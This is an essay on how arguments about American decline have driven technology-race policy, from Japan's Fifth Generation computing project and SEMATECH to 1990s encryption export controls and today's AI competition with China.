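# Racing China on AI and the idea of American decline: competition arguments in US technology policy since the 1990s

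## Relative decline and the explanations for a technology race

Since the late 2010s, many American officials, executives and researchers have described the development of artificial intelligence (AI) as a race against China that one of the two countries will win. They use this framing to argue for limits on selling advanced chips to China, public spending on chip factories and research, and lighter regulation of American AI companies. Such arguments are older than modern AI. American computer makers feared Japanese competition in the 1980s, and in the 1990s companies and security agencies fought over the export of encryption software and fast computers.

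Some people who call for a race with China say that the United States is ahead and must protect its lead, while others say that it is falling behind and must catch up, but both groups often want the same policies. *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (Drexel, 2026) notes that officials in Washington warn about losing to China, while the default ambition of many leaders is "breakaway tech dominance", a lead large enough to shift the balance of power. Evidence that American models are well ahead should reassure people who want a race because they fear decline, but people who expect AI to give its first owner lasting control have no reason to relax until the race is over.

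### Measured decline and perceived decline

The Harvard political scientist Joseph Nye distinguished two kinds of decline in The Korea Times (2011). In absolute decline, or decay, a country loses resources or the ability to use them well. In relative decline, it loses standing because other countries' resources grow faster or because those countries use theirs better. Nye illustrated the difference with the 17th-century Netherlands, writing in *The myth of American decline* that Britain outstripped it at sea but the Dutch economy, society and art remained strong.

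Suppose that country A produces 100 units a year and country B produces 40. Ten years later, A produces 120 and B produces 90. A has grown by a fifth, so it has not declined in absolute terms, but its output has gone from 2.5 times B's to about 1.3 times B's. If both keep the same growth rates for another decade, A will produce 144 and B about 203. At the ten-year mark, an official in A can truthfully say both "we are ahead", which describes the level, and "we are losing ground", which describes the trend. Part of the disagreement over who is winning may therefore be only apparent. It is still an open question whether the level or the trend moves people to act.

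A country's measured decline can also differ from its people's sense of decline. In *Resurrecting Retrenchment*, a policy brief for Harvard's Belfer Center, the political scientists Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent say a great power is in acute relative decline only if it loses a place in the ranking by share of world economic output and the loss lasts at least five years. Zelikow (2019), in *Decline or Renewal?*, reviewed their later book and observed that none of its sixteen cases since 1870 is American. Yet by his own rough count, Americans have had at least eight bouts of declinism, the belief that their country is losing its standing. The same standard also excludes China's Great Leap Forward, when tens of millions starved. Zelikow would rather have listed the periods when a country held a great debate about its decline, because people act on such beliefs whether or not an outside expert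 thinks them true. That list seems better for explaining why people call for a race, though the economic measure is still necessary for judging whether they are right.

A person may also believe that the country is slipping in general and leading in AI. Blanchette and Hass (2025), in *Know Your Rival, Know Yourself*, an essay in Foreign Affairs, gave figures for both halves of that picture. In 2023 China made close to 60 per cent of the world's electric vehicles and 80 per cent of its batteries, while American companies developed 61 significant AI models to China's 15. (The AI gap looks much smaller now: Drexel put Chinese laboratories only months behind in June 2026.) To someone who sees the world this way, AI is the remedy for ground lost elsewhere. Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, heard a crude version at a San Francisco party, where a guest dismissed worries about manufacturing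 "because AI will solve it for us". Wang told the story in an annual letter quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*

### How an export control works

An export control is a legal requirement to obtain a government licence before sending listed goods, software or knowledge abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department runs the system for most dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses, and the State Department runs a stricter one for weapons. An exporter first looks for its product on the control list, where entries often set a technical threshold such as a computing speed. Whether it needs a licence then depends on the destination, the buyer and the intended use, so the same chip may need a licence for one country but not for another. If the exporter must apply, Commerce consults other departments, including Defense and State,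 and approves the sale, approves it with conditions or refuses it. The rules usually set out in advance how Commerce will treat applications, and under a "presumption of denial" the licence requirement is almost a ban. An engineer who shows controlled designs to a foreign colleague inside the United States may also be exporting them.

Export controls achieve little if the buyer can get an equivalent product from another country. American export law has for decades directed the Commerce Department to consider this "foreign availability," meaning whether foreign suppliers offer comparable quality in quantities large enough to make a control ineffective. Where they do, American sellers lose business and the buyer still gets what it needs. The government can then drop the control, persuade the other supplier countries to adopt it, or keep it on security grounds. During the Cold War, Washington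 mostly chose persuasion and agreed common lists with its allies, but the lists worked only to the extent that the allies' companies complied. *Histories of Decline* (Phenomenal World, 2026) recounts how the Japanese company Toshiba knowingly evaded the allied controls in the early 1980s and sold the Soviet Union eight computer-controlled machine tools. The Pentagon blamed the sale for quieter Soviet submarines.

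Export controls therefore require a lead, at least in the controlled item, because a country that has fallen behind has little to withhold. It can still subsidise, train and build.

### What declining powers do

Several theories of international politics connect decline with conflict. In power transition theory, founded by the political scientist A. F. K. Organski, countries grow at different speeds and the danger comes when a challenger approaches the leader in power. Organski and Jacek Kugler wrote in 1980, in a passage reproduced in the P2P Foundation's *A. F. K. Organski's Power Transition Theory*, that the leader may then start a war out of fright, to reverse the challenger's gain, or the challenger may start one to make that gain permanent. Gilpin's *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) borrows from economics to argue that a state tries to change the international order when its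 relative power grows or the cost of change falls, and stops when the costs of further change would exceed the benefits. Gilpin was writing amid alarm about Soviet strength, and the Soviet Union then collapsed without a great war. He had warned that the theory was not meant to predict particular events.

Levy's *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987) gives the most careful account of the declining side's reasoning. Leaders who see a rival gaining may conclude that it is better to fight now than later. Levy argues that this temptation depends on the leaders' perceptions. It grows with how fast they expect their military position to erode, how inferior they expect to become, how likely they think a later war is, and how likely they think they are to win one now at an acceptable cost. Leaders of a country that is growing in absolute terms can feel this pressure if its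 adversary is growing faster, as with country A above.

In a footnote, Levy mentioned two alternatives to war, alliances and "a policy of industrial revitalization", and thought that a state might prefer the industrial course when the military threat was not too immediate. The footnote is closer to today's technology policy than his main argument is. Export controls resemble a peaceful form of preventive action, since they are meant to slow a rival while the state still can. No democracy had ever started a preventive war, according to *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992), although Zelikow notes that Americans considered one against the Soviet Union between 1949 and 1954.

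A state that is not declining can also refuse to trade with a rival. The political scientist Joseph Grieco argued in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) that states worry about partners who gain more than they do, because no authority stands above states to protect them. Lieshout quotes him as saying that such a state will turn down even an arrangement that brings it "large absolute gains". If a sale of chips is worth 3 to the seller's country and 5 to the buyer's, the seller's satisfaction can be written as U = V − k(W − V), where V is its own gain, W is the buyer's gain and k is how much it minds the difference. Here U = 3 − 2k, so the seller refuses once k exceeds 1.5. The value of k might be near zero with a close ally and high with a feared adversary. The formula does not depend on which country is ahead or how the gap between them is changing.

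In his reply to this school, *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, Duncan Snidal accepted that such worries impede cooperation between two states and showed that they matter less as the number of competitors grows. Foreign availability is a practical reason to expect the same in the chip trade. If a third country will make the sale, the state that refuses gives up its 3 and the buyer still gets its 5.

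Declining powers have mostly pulled back. In *Graceful Decline?*, MacDonald and Parent (2011) compared eighteen cases of acute relative decline since 1870 and found retrenchment, a deliberate cut in foreign commitments and their costs, in eleven to fifteen of them. War broke out around the time a rival overtook the declining power in only one to four cases. Over five years, declining powers raised military spending by 2.2 per cent, against 8.4 per cent for other great powers, and the faster a state declined, the more it cut back. Parent later called decline "one of the biggest causes of peace" in the University of Notre Dame's *Joseph Parent on What Happens When Great Powers Decline*.

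Their claim that retrenchment works is weaker than their claim that it is common. Six of the fifteen states that retrenched regained their rank, while none of the three that did not retrench regained theirs. But if each of those three had also had a 40 per cent chance of recovery, all three would still have failed about one time in five. Zelikow, who agrees with the general argument, gives examples both for and against it. Mao's China became more aggressive during the Great Leap Forward, breaking with Moscow and attacking India, but sought friendship with the United States after the Cultural Revolution.

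Decline does not by itself imply a technology race. A government that believes its country is declining can reduce its commitments, rely more on allies, rebuild its industry or try to hold its rival back. Only the last two resemble a technology race, and a government confident of its lead might also do both.

### The decline debate of 1987 to 1990

The best-known American argument about decline came from Paul Kennedy, a British historian at Yale, who published *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* around the start of 1988. Kennedy argued that military strength rests on economic strength, and that economies grow unevenly, partly because technological breakthroughs favour some societies over others. Leading powers therefore tend to end up with more commitments than they can sustain, which Kennedy called imperial overstretch. The book sold around two million copies, and readers took it as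 a prophecy of American decline, with Japan as the likely winner. In the closing chapter, however, Kennedy asked how the United States should manage its relative decline, which led to the question of where it should pull back. This position was closer to recommending retrenchment than a race.

In *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers redux*, Kennedy (2023) admitted that the original book might have been poorly timed if it had appeared three years later, when the Soviet Union was dissolving and Japan's expansion had stalled. Kennedy kept the argument and applied it to China, which has a far larger population than either earlier rival.

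Samuel Huntington, a Harvard political scientist, replied in *The U.S.: Decline or Renewal?* (1988) that Americans had gone through five waves of declinism since the 1950s, beginning with the shock of Sputnik, the Soviet satellite launched in 1957. Each time, the predicted decline had not happened. Huntington still thought the warnings were useful, writing that "the declinists play an indispensable role in preventing what they are predicting". On this view, fear of decline can prompt the effort that prevents it. The argument is hard to test, because it treats failed predictions of decline as support, but the predictions would also have failed if the country had never been in danger. *Same Old Songs* (2009), published in The American Interest, raised a simpler objection, that earlier false alarms do not show that the next one is false.

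Nye disputed the use of 1945 as the starting point for measuring American decline. In *Are We Really Going the Way of the British Empire?*, Nye told American Heritage around 1991 that the United States produced perhaps half of the world's output in 1945, about 35 per cent in 1950 and 23 per cent by 1975, where the share then settled. Because the share had been about a quarter in 1938, before the war damaged other economies, Nye read the fall as a return to normal, though people who grew up at the peak would still feel it as decline. Nye's remedies were mostly domestic, such as better schools and a smaller budget deficit, along with open trade.

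Writers on industry linked decline to technology policy more directly. In *Industrial Competitiveness and American National Security*, Borrus and Zysman (1991) argued that the debate about competitiveness "must become a debate about national security", since failing technological leadership would soon undermine American power. Their argument is much closer to the present language about AI than anything in Kennedy.

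Blanchette and Hass update Huntington's argument for China. They argue that American leaders habitually overrate their rivals, partly because democracies discuss their failings in public while autocracies hide theirs. Overrating rivals has sometimes helped the country, as when fear of Soviet rockets led to NASA and new money for science teaching, but it also helped lead the country into Vietnam and Iraq. They want Washington to build on its strengths, including AI, and to consider China's debts, ageing population and property slump as well as its factories. They consider an overestimate useful if it prompts constructive action without paranoia or commitments the country cannot sustain, a test that is easier to apply afterwards than at the time. They concede that underrating a rival can also do harm, as it did with Nazi Germany in the 1930s. Scobell and He (2026) object to the whole debate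 over China's strength. In their view, those who warn against underrating China, those who think it overrated and those who want to assess it accurately all study its capabilities and neglect what Beijing intends to do with them.

### Four explanations and what each would predict

The *decline explanation* holds that Americans call for a race because they believe their country is behind or falling behind. It follows the pattern of Huntington's waves, in which a shock is followed by public alarm and then a burst of spending. The belief may be about AI itself or about the country in general. Someone who wants AI to make up for lost factories may believe the country is falling behind but be sure that American AI leads, so asking people only who is ahead in AI would miss that belief.

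The *lead explanation* is that people who call for a race believe their country is ahead and want to keep or use the lead. Zelikow's history lends this some support, since success has often made governments bolder than failure has. The United States tried gradual escalation in Vietnam after it had worked in the Cuban Missile Crisis, and went into Iraq after an easy start in Afghanistan. Levy also cites experiments in which people would pay more to avoid a loss than to get an equal gain, so a country with a lead may try harder to keep it than a follower tries to catch up.

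Under the *stakes explanation*, the present ranking hardly matters, because those calling for a race expect AI to give its first owner a lasting advantage. Wang traces this idea in Silicon Valley to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for the possibility that an AI that improves itself might put its owner beyond any rival's reach within weeks or hours. Wang doubts this, because unless the advantage were decisive at once, Chinese laboratories would follow closely, as the Soviet Union did with the atomic bomb. Drexel points out that the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. Sam Roggeveen of the Lowy Institute replies that being first with the bomb did matter in the Second World War, but he is less sure that it did in the Cold War. Whether AI is a race therefore depends on how powerful one expects it to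 become and on which of those two conflicts the present rivalry resembles.

According to the *interest explanation*, companies and agencies invoke the rival to obtain policies that benefit them. The standard precedent is the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. Various experts claimed that the Soviet Union had thousands of long-range missiles, about a hundred times the CIA's estimate, which was itself too high. The claim helped John F. Kennedy win the presidency in 1960, and Phenomenal World notes that Henry Jackson, the senator who demanded a "National Week of Shame and Danger" after Sputnik, was a friend of the aircraft maker Boeing. But people who profit from an alarm can still be sincere, and there were real grounds for concern in those years, since the Soviet Union had launched Sputnik and American growth was slow.

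If one of these explanations is right, the calls for a race should come from particular people, at particular times and for particular policies:

| Explanation | Who calls for a race | When | For which policies | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decline | People who rate the United States as behind or slipping, including many with nothing to gain | After a rival's visible success; less when the rival stumbles | Research money, education, subsidies, fewer domestic rules | Calls grow while the callers report a secure lead and no wider worry about the country |
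| Lead | People who rate the United States as ahead, especially officials who oversee scarce technology | While the country holds something that rivals cannot buy elsewhere | Export controls and secrecy, or promotion of American products abroad | Strong support for controls on goods that China already makes or can buy from others |
| Stakes | People who expect AI to become extremely powerful soon, whoever they think is ahead | After any leap in capability, American ones included | Speed at the frontier, more computing power, protection of models from theft | People who expect only modest progress call for a race just as often |
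| Interest | Companies and agencies that stand to gain | When a rule, budget or contract is pending | Whatever suits the speaker: a chip seller wants exports, a seller's competitor may want controls | Speakers support policies that cost them money or authority |

One person can fit several of the rows. A shrinking lead is the hardest case to sort, because an official who wants export controls may be acting out of confidence in the current lead or fear of its decline. Levy met the same difficulty with wars, because different motives can produce identical behaviour and a government bent on conquest may claim self-defence. Levy's answer was to examine what the decision-makers themselves wanted. With AI, the best evidence would be what the same people ask for when the balance changes, for instance whether an official who defended controls by citing a wide American lead drops them, keeps them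 or finds a new reason once the lead has narrowed.

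## Fear of losing computing to Japan and India, 1982 to 1996

The United States raced Japan, an ally, on AI decades before it raced China. In October 1981 the Japanese government announced a ten-year programme to build "fifth-generation" computers, which would draw conclusions from stored knowledge and converse in ordinary language. Engineers usually numbered the four earlier generations by their components: vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits, and chips holding many thousands of transistors each. Japanese companies had already taken large shares of the American markets for cars, televisions and memory chips, and some Americans expected them to do the same in computing.

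### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) opened the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) in Tokyo in April 1982. ICOT began with about forty researchers on loan from eight electronics companies and two laboratories. Its director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, insisted that all of them be under 35. After a visit, Feigenbaum and McCorduck reported in *The fifth generation* (1984) that a few of the companies had lent staff only under pressure from MITI and expected the project to embarrass Japan.

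The project used logic programming, in which the programmer writes down facts and rules instead of listing the steps the computer must take, and the computer searches for a chain of rules that answers a question. For example, given that Aiko is Ken's parent, that Ken is Yumi's parent, and that a parent's parent is a grandparent, the computer can work out that Aiko is Yumi's grandparent. With thousands of rules, the number of possible chains becomes enormous, so ICOT planned machines with hundreds of processors that would explore many chains at once. MITI wanted to answer the charge that Japan only copied foreign technology, although logic programming itself came from Marseille and London.

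The Japanese government planned to spend about $450 million on the Fifth Generation project and hoped that industry would at least match it. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the final investment at 54 billion yen, or $417 million. By the end of the project, ICOT had built five models of its parallel machine, the largest with 512 processors. ICOT reported that a theorem-proving program ran 220 times faster on 256 processors than on one, which is 86 per cent of the theoretical maximum. It declared the project a success when it closed in March 1993.

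There was little demand for what the Fifth Generation project produced. A New York Times report from June 1992, reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, described the project as "fizzling to a close". It had missed many of its goals, Japan's own computer makers had little use for the technology, and the government was offering the software free to anyone, including foreigners. The computer scientist Ehud Shapiro, who had followed the project from the start, thought, however, that ICOT had met its technical goals, but had shown only that logic programming was practical, not that it was better than the alternatives (Shapiro 1992). He put this down partly to ICOT writing the applications itself instead of leaving them to the people who needed them. ICOT spent the next two years moving its software onto ordinary Unix computers, which suggests that there was no longer much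 reason to build special machines for it.

### The warning of 1983

In 1983, when ICOT was a year old, the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the science writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*. Feigenbaum was a pioneer of expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's judgement by applying a large store of rules. The two estimated that the United States was two to three years ahead of Japan, but wrote that "we are squandering our lead at the rate of one day per day", a line quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *The great race*.

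That sentence describes both a lead and a decline, and the stakes in the book were very high. In the article version, Feigenbaum and McCorduck wrote that superiority in knowledge technology gives its holder "an unequivocal advantage" in personal power, national economics or warfare, and that Japan might have it by the middle of the 1990s. They listed five options for the United States: muddle through, form industrial consortia, start a joint venture with Japan, concentrate on software, or found a national laboratory for knowledge technology. They preferred the laboratory, which would have worked in Feigenbaum's own field. The software option came closest to what happened, and they had described it as building on America's strong point.

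John McCarthy, Feigenbaum's colleague at Stanford, who had given artificial intelligence its name, was not convinced. In a draft titled *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (McCarthy, 1983), he objected to language suggesting "a battle to the death" that only one country's computer industry could survive. He expected ICOT to build its parallel machines, since that was straightforward engineering. But when he visited, he learned that nobody there was working on common-sense reasoning, his own subject. He thought such goals needed scientific discoveries, which nobody could schedule. He therefore thought an American project modelled on the Apollo moon programme would be disastrous, since its managers would cut everything outside the plan before anyone knew what mattered. McCarthy's forecast for ICOT was the better one, though he too had a stake in the debate, because he wanted the government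 to fund proposals that researchers thought up themselves.

McCarthy also noticed that Western computer scientists were using the Japanese project to spur their governments. Some were fairly open about it. A paper from about 1984, which the Nautilus Institute (2012) put online, reported almost unanimous agreement that national security required American dominance in computing. It added that "the Japanese may have done a great service" by drawing attention to the need for faster progress.

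### The American response

To compete with Japan, about a dozen American companies formed a research consortium in Austin, Texas, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC). They hired Bobby Ray Inman, a retired admiral who had run the National Security Agency, to lead it. Antitrust law discouraged competitors from doing research together, and Congress relaxed it in 1984. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *SEMATECH* traces the change to the success of an earlier Japanese programme in which rival companies had developed chips jointly.

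The Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, began the Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983. Its plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), proposed spending about $600 million over five years on a driverless military vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. Each application was meant to advance the technology it depended on. The vehicle needed machine vision, which needed faster computers, which in turn needed new chips. The plan's executive summary justifies the program almost entirely on military grounds, above all the need to fight larger forces, and does not mention Japan.

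DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, sold the programme by tying it both to President Reagan's military build-up and to worry in Congress about the Japanese challenge, according to *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that DARPA commissioned and then stopped funding. Robert Kahn, who had conceived the programme, gave a third reason, his belief that the country that dominated information processing would "possess the keys to world leadership in the twenty-first century". DARPA spent an extra $1 billion on computing research over ten years. According to Roland and Shiman, the programme never achieved the machine intelligence it had promised, but it produced some notable advances in parallel computing, and its managers reorganised the work around those under the name of high-performance computing. In this respect it ended much like the Japanese programme.

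By 1985 Japan had already overtaken the United States as the largest producer of semiconductors, and American chipmakers accused Japanese companies of selling chips abroad below cost, a practice known as dumping. In an agreement of September 1986, Japan promised to monitor export prices. In a side letter, it acknowledged the American industry's hope that foreign companies would have a fifth of the Japanese chip market within five years. The US government soon judged that Japan was not complying, and in April 1987 Reagan put tariffs of 100 per cent on about $300 million of Japanese goods. Memory chips became more expensive, which enriched the Japanese companies that sold them and hurt American computer makers, whose interests differed from those of American chipmakers.

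Fourteen American chipmakers formed SEMATECH, a consortium to improve manufacturing, and from fiscal 1988 the Defense Department paid half of its annual budget of about $200 million. It aimed to regain world leadership in manufacturing within five years. In 1989, an internal study found that members planned to buy less than 40 per cent of the equipment for their advanced factories from American suppliers, and SEMATECH moved much of its money to rescuing those suppliers. *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992), a report by Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, concluded that the American industry would reach parity with Japan in equipment, but not leadership, by the end of 1992, and that Japanese companies would still make chips more cheaply because a higher share of their output worked.

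The consortium also put $75 million into GCA, an American maker of the machines that print circuits onto silicon, but the company still closed, according to CSIS's *Implementing the CHIPS Act*. American chipmakers stopped losing market share, but *SEMATECH's Technological Progress and Proposed R&D Program*, another GAO report from 1992, left open how much of this was due to SEMATECH.

### Software factories and the American programmer

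In *Japan's Software Factories* (1991), Michael Cusumano of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gave Americans reason to doubt that software was safer than chips from Japanese competition. Hitachi had opened a software factory in 1969, and Toshiba, NEC and Fujitsu built their own in the following decade. These companies organised programming like manufacturing. They set standard procedures, trained large teams in them, recorded defects and traced their causes, and kept libraries of tested, reusable components. The method suited work in which each job resembled the last, such as Toshiba's control systems for power stations, and Japanese teams reported few defects. Arora, Branstetter and Drev (2010) read the same evidence differently in *Going Soft*, citing Cusumano for the point that Japanese companies were trying to get more out of scarce programmers.

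The consultant Edward Yourdon, who had helped develop a widely used method of designing programs, took the fear furthest. In *Decline and Fall of the American Programmer* (1992), he compared programmers to the dodo and predicted mass unemployment among them by the end of the decade. He blamed foreign rivals rather than clever machines, writing that "international competition will put American programmers out of work", as Japanese competition had done to car workers in the 1970s.

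By then the threat included India as well as Japan. In a 1999 Slashdot review of the sequel, *Rise and Resurrection of the American Programmer*, a reader called SEGV summarised Yourdon's premise as a claim that North American programmers cost more, produced less and wrote worse software than programmers elsewhere. The labour cost of a finished program is roughly the programmer's wage divided by output, so a programmer who earns eight times as much as a rival in Bangalore can keep the job by being eight times as productive, or by writing programs so much better that customers pay the difference. Yourdon denied that Americans did either, and if he was right, their higher wages would lose them the work.

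Yourdon reversed himself in the 1996 sequel. By then the World Wide Web was spreading, Microsoft had released Windows 95, and Sun Microsystems had introduced Java, a programming language meant to run on any computer. The sequel has chapters on the internet, Java, Microsoft and "good-enough software", the idea that a product with known defects may still be the right one to sell if customers care more about its features and early release. Accepting that idea means revising the original case, because a low defect rate becomes only one of several virtues. Software companies were also inventing new products, which a comparison of how cheaply different countries could write existing ones did not capture.

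The unemployment Yourdon predicted did not arrive. A British academic, in an article that borrowed his title *The Decline and Fall of the American Programmer*, noted that programmers were instead in short supply in the late 1990s, partly because companies had to repair old software before 2000, and that the shortage outlasted the repairs. Balatchandirane, Blasgen and colleagues calculated in *The Country Perspective* that American companies took about 80 per cent of the world's software and services revenue in 2004. India's software export industry earned about $12 billion in 2005, roughly equal to Microsoft's profit. These figures describe companies, but Yourdon had written about jobs. The same study estimated that only half of the world's packaged-software workers were in the United States. The worry about jobs returned in the offshoring debate of 2003 and 2004.

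### What Japanese and American patents showed

*Going Soft* offers the most detailed test of why the forecasts about Japan failed. Arora and colleagues suspected that innovation throughout information technology, including hardware, had come to depend on software, and that American companies were better placed for this change. They took the American patents granted in this field between 1980 and 2002 and classed the 104,407 that contained the words "software" or "computer program" as software. Then they counted how often the remaining patents, for chips and machines, cited the software ones. A patent cites earlier inventions related to it, so a disk-drive patent that cites software patents probably draws on software.

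A hardware patent granted in 2002 was almost four times more likely to cite a software patent than one granted in 1992, after adjusting for the growing number of software patents available to cite. Japanese inventions drew on software less, but the size of the difference is uncertain. They were 93 per cent less likely than others to cite software patents in one version of the model, and 39 per cent less likely in another that was limited to software citations.

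The next step was to compare about 140 American and 98 Japanese companies between 1983 and 1999. Arora and colleagues estimated, in simplified form,

ln(patents) = a + b × ln(research spending) + d × (1 if the company is Japanese),

with further terms for the sector and the period. The number d measures how many more or fewer patents a Japanese company obtained than an American one for the same research budget, and because the equation is in logarithms, the ratio between them is e to the power d. For all sectors together d fell from 0.40 in the mid-1980s to −0.60 in the late 1990s, so Japanese companies went from 149 patents for every 100 American ones to 55. The table converts the results for each sector in the same way.

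| Sector | Software patents as a share of all patents, 1993–99 | Japanese patents per 100 American, same research spending, 1983–88 | 1989–93 | 1994–99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronics | 1% | 58 | 40 | 78 |
| Semiconductors | 15% | 125 | 97 | 41 |
| Computer hardware | 23% | 249 | 113 | 87 |

Japanese companies lost ground in industries where software mattered and gained ground in electronics, which depended on it very little. The losses did not match software use exactly, since the companies' relative output fell by about two-thirds in both semiconductors and hardware, although hardware used more software. The semiconductor figures also cover only a few Japanese companies.

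Stock prices showed a similar pattern. Investors came to value American companies' research more highly during the 1990s but continued to place almost no value on Japanese companies' research. Once Arora and colleagues adjusted for how much software each company used, the American gain was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

They also tried to rule out other explanations. Japan's financial bubble burst around 1990, but a general slump should have hurt electronics as much as hardware. To test whether venture capital explained the American recovery, they dropped companies that went public after the 1995 stock offering of Netscape, which made an early web browser. They also removed patents connected with universities and companies that owned a dominant technical standard. The results held each time. The sample excluded software companies such as Microsoft, so the comparison probably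 understates the American advantage.

A shortage of skilled workers may have kept Japanese companies from writing more software. In 1995 the United States added about 68 per cent more information-technology workers than Japan did, and by 2001 nearly three times as many, mostly because of temporary visas for skilled foreigners. American customers were also using the equivalent of more than 120,000 full-time programmers in India. Japanese companies' patents also support this explanation. Only 6 per cent of those they invented in Japan were for software, against 33 per cent of those they invented in the United States.

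The study cannot establish that software caused the reversal, and Arora and colleagues call their evidence suggestive. Companies were not randomly assigned to countries or sectors, so another change in the same sectors in the same years could have produced the same pattern. Patents record only the inventions that companies choose to protect, and the law on patenting software changed during the period. It is also hard to distinguish a shortage of programmers from managers' slowness to see that they needed them, because the managers who saw the need first would also have been the ones to open laboratories abroad.

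### Whether countries compete

The economist Paul Krugman had helped to develop the theory that temporary government support could give a country a lasting lead in an industry, work that Arora and colleagues trace partly to the rise of Japanese electronics. But in *Competitiveness: A Dangerous Obsession*, published in Foreign Affairs in 1994, he attacked the assumption behind most of these fears, that countries compete as companies do. He argued that a country, unlike a company, does not go out of business when it cannot pay its bills. Pepsi's success is also mostly Coca-Cola's loss, because Coca-Cola sells almost nothing to Pepsi's workers, whereas Japan is a customer and supplier of the United States as well as a rival.

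Trade can lower a country's living standards if its exports become cheaper relative to its imports, because an hour's work then buys fewer foreign goods. To measure this effect, Krugman compared what Americans produced in an hour with what that production could buy. From 1959 to 1973, output per hour grew by 1.85 per cent a year and its purchasing power by 1.87 per cent. From 1973 to 1990, the figures were 0.73 and 0.65 per cent. The 1.12-point slowdown in domestic productivity growth therefore accounted for more than nine-tenths of the 1.22-point slowdown in purchasing power growth. Krugman feared that talk of competitiveness would lead to wasteful subsidies and trade wars. He also thought politicians liked it because a foreign rival made hard domestic measures easier to justify.

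Foreign Affairs printed several replies a few months later. Clyde Prestowitz, a former trade negotiator, argued that some contests do have a winner and a loser, citing a large Saudi order for airliners that American manufacturers had won over Europe's Airbus. Lester Thurow of MIT agreed that a country's living standard depends mostly on its own productivity, but he thought it also mattered whether the country had high-paying industries, and that comparison with the best foreign companies showed where to improve. Krugman accused the critics of careless arithmetic. His figures do seem decisive on average incomes, but they do not settle the question of power. He did not claim that they did, and wrote that Japanese growth could reduce American status without reducing American living standards. A person could accept everything in his essay and still want to keep a military lead in chips, but could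 not also claim that losing the chip industry would make the whole country poor.

### Which skills the forecasts missed

The alarm of these years was at least partly sincere. Feigenbaum was still worried in February 1994, a year after ICOT's project had ended. The Stanford University News Service's *Japan's use of artificial intelligence equals U.S* reports that he told a scientific meeting that the United States led in basic research on expert systems but that its use of them was "good but getting worse". Yourdon later predicted that computer failures in January 2000 would make New York resemble Beirut. The computer scientist Peter Norvig wondered whether Yourdon had learned that disaster sells, but also quotes him as saying that he had already moved to rural New Mexico.

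Both forecasts relied on comparisons with the car industry. Yourdon expected American programmers to lose work to foreign competitors, as car workers had. Feigenbaum and McCorduck compared the AI of their day to the hand-built automobiles of 1890 and expected Japan to mass-produce it. Japan had succeeded in cars through low defect rates, steady improvement and patient investment. But the computing industry changed direction within a single ten-year plan, and the New York Times observed in its report on the Fifth Generation that Japan's ability to stick to a plan had become a liability.

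Huntington defended declinism on the grounds that warnings of decline prompt the effort that averts it. The events of this period give that argument only limited support. The warnings led to MCC, Strategic Computing and SEMATECH, but the first two did not create the software industry that overtook Japan, and it is uncertain how much SEMATECH contributed to the recovery of chipmaking. If Arora and colleagues are right about labour, the supply of foreign programmers, whom Yourdon had warned about as competitors, helped American companies more than any of these programmes did.

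## Encryption export controls and the software industry, 1991 to 2000

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Governments had long kept encryption largely to themselves, but by the early 1990s companies wanted to build it into email, office programs and web browsers, and some programmers were giving it away. In 1991 the American programmer Philip Zimmermann wrote PGP, a free email encryption program that people abroad could soon download. American law still classed such software as a weapon. Yourdon had predicted the decline of the American software industry in 1992, but by the middle of the decade it led the world, and it complained that this law would cause it to lose that lead to foreign competitors.

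### Encryption as a munition

The Arms Export Control Act allows the president to keep a Munitions List of military goods, and its regulations covered software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy". Because the rule depended on what a program could do, it applied even when the buyer was a hospital. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a National Research Council study that Congress had requested, describes the licensing process. Exporters applied to the State Department, usually for a separate licence for each sale. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, advised on the risk. Officials could take as long as they needed and could refuse on general grounds of national interest. They sometimes kept their reasons classified, and no court could review the decision.

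Export rules were much less strict for products on the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods. Commerce had to decide within 120 days, could refuse only on specific grounds, and had to consider whether foreign companies sold an equivalent. Exporters therefore asked the State Department to transfer their products to that list. Under a 1992 agreement with the Software Publishers Association, a trade group, the State Department routinely transferred mass-market programs with keys of 40 bits. Software for bank transactions could use keys of any length. The foreign offices of American companies could usually get licences for stronger products, though one company had waited more than a year and still had not received a licence that officials had said would be no problem.

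### Forty bits and fifty-six

A key is a string of bits, each 0 or 1, so every extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possibilities, or about 1.1 trillion. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government had adopted in the 1970s for unclassified data, used 56-bit keys. The 16 extra bits gave it 2¹⁶, or 65,536, times as many possible keys.

Anyone can break a code by trying every key, and will on average find the right one about halfway through. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used this method to break a message encrypted with a 40-bit key, using a single graphics computer that cost $83,000. At 830,000 keys a second, the computer would have needed 15 days to try them all, and it found the right one in 8. It would have needed about 2,700 years to try every 56-bit key. To try them all in 15 days, an attacker could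 have bought 65,536 of these computers for $5.4 billion, though purpose-built machines would have been cheaper. The National Research Council thought that only very determined and well-funded organisations could break 56-bit DES this way during the next decade. It assumed that computers double in speed every 18 months. At that rate each added bit delays an attacker with a fixed budget by 18 months, and 16 bits by 24 years.

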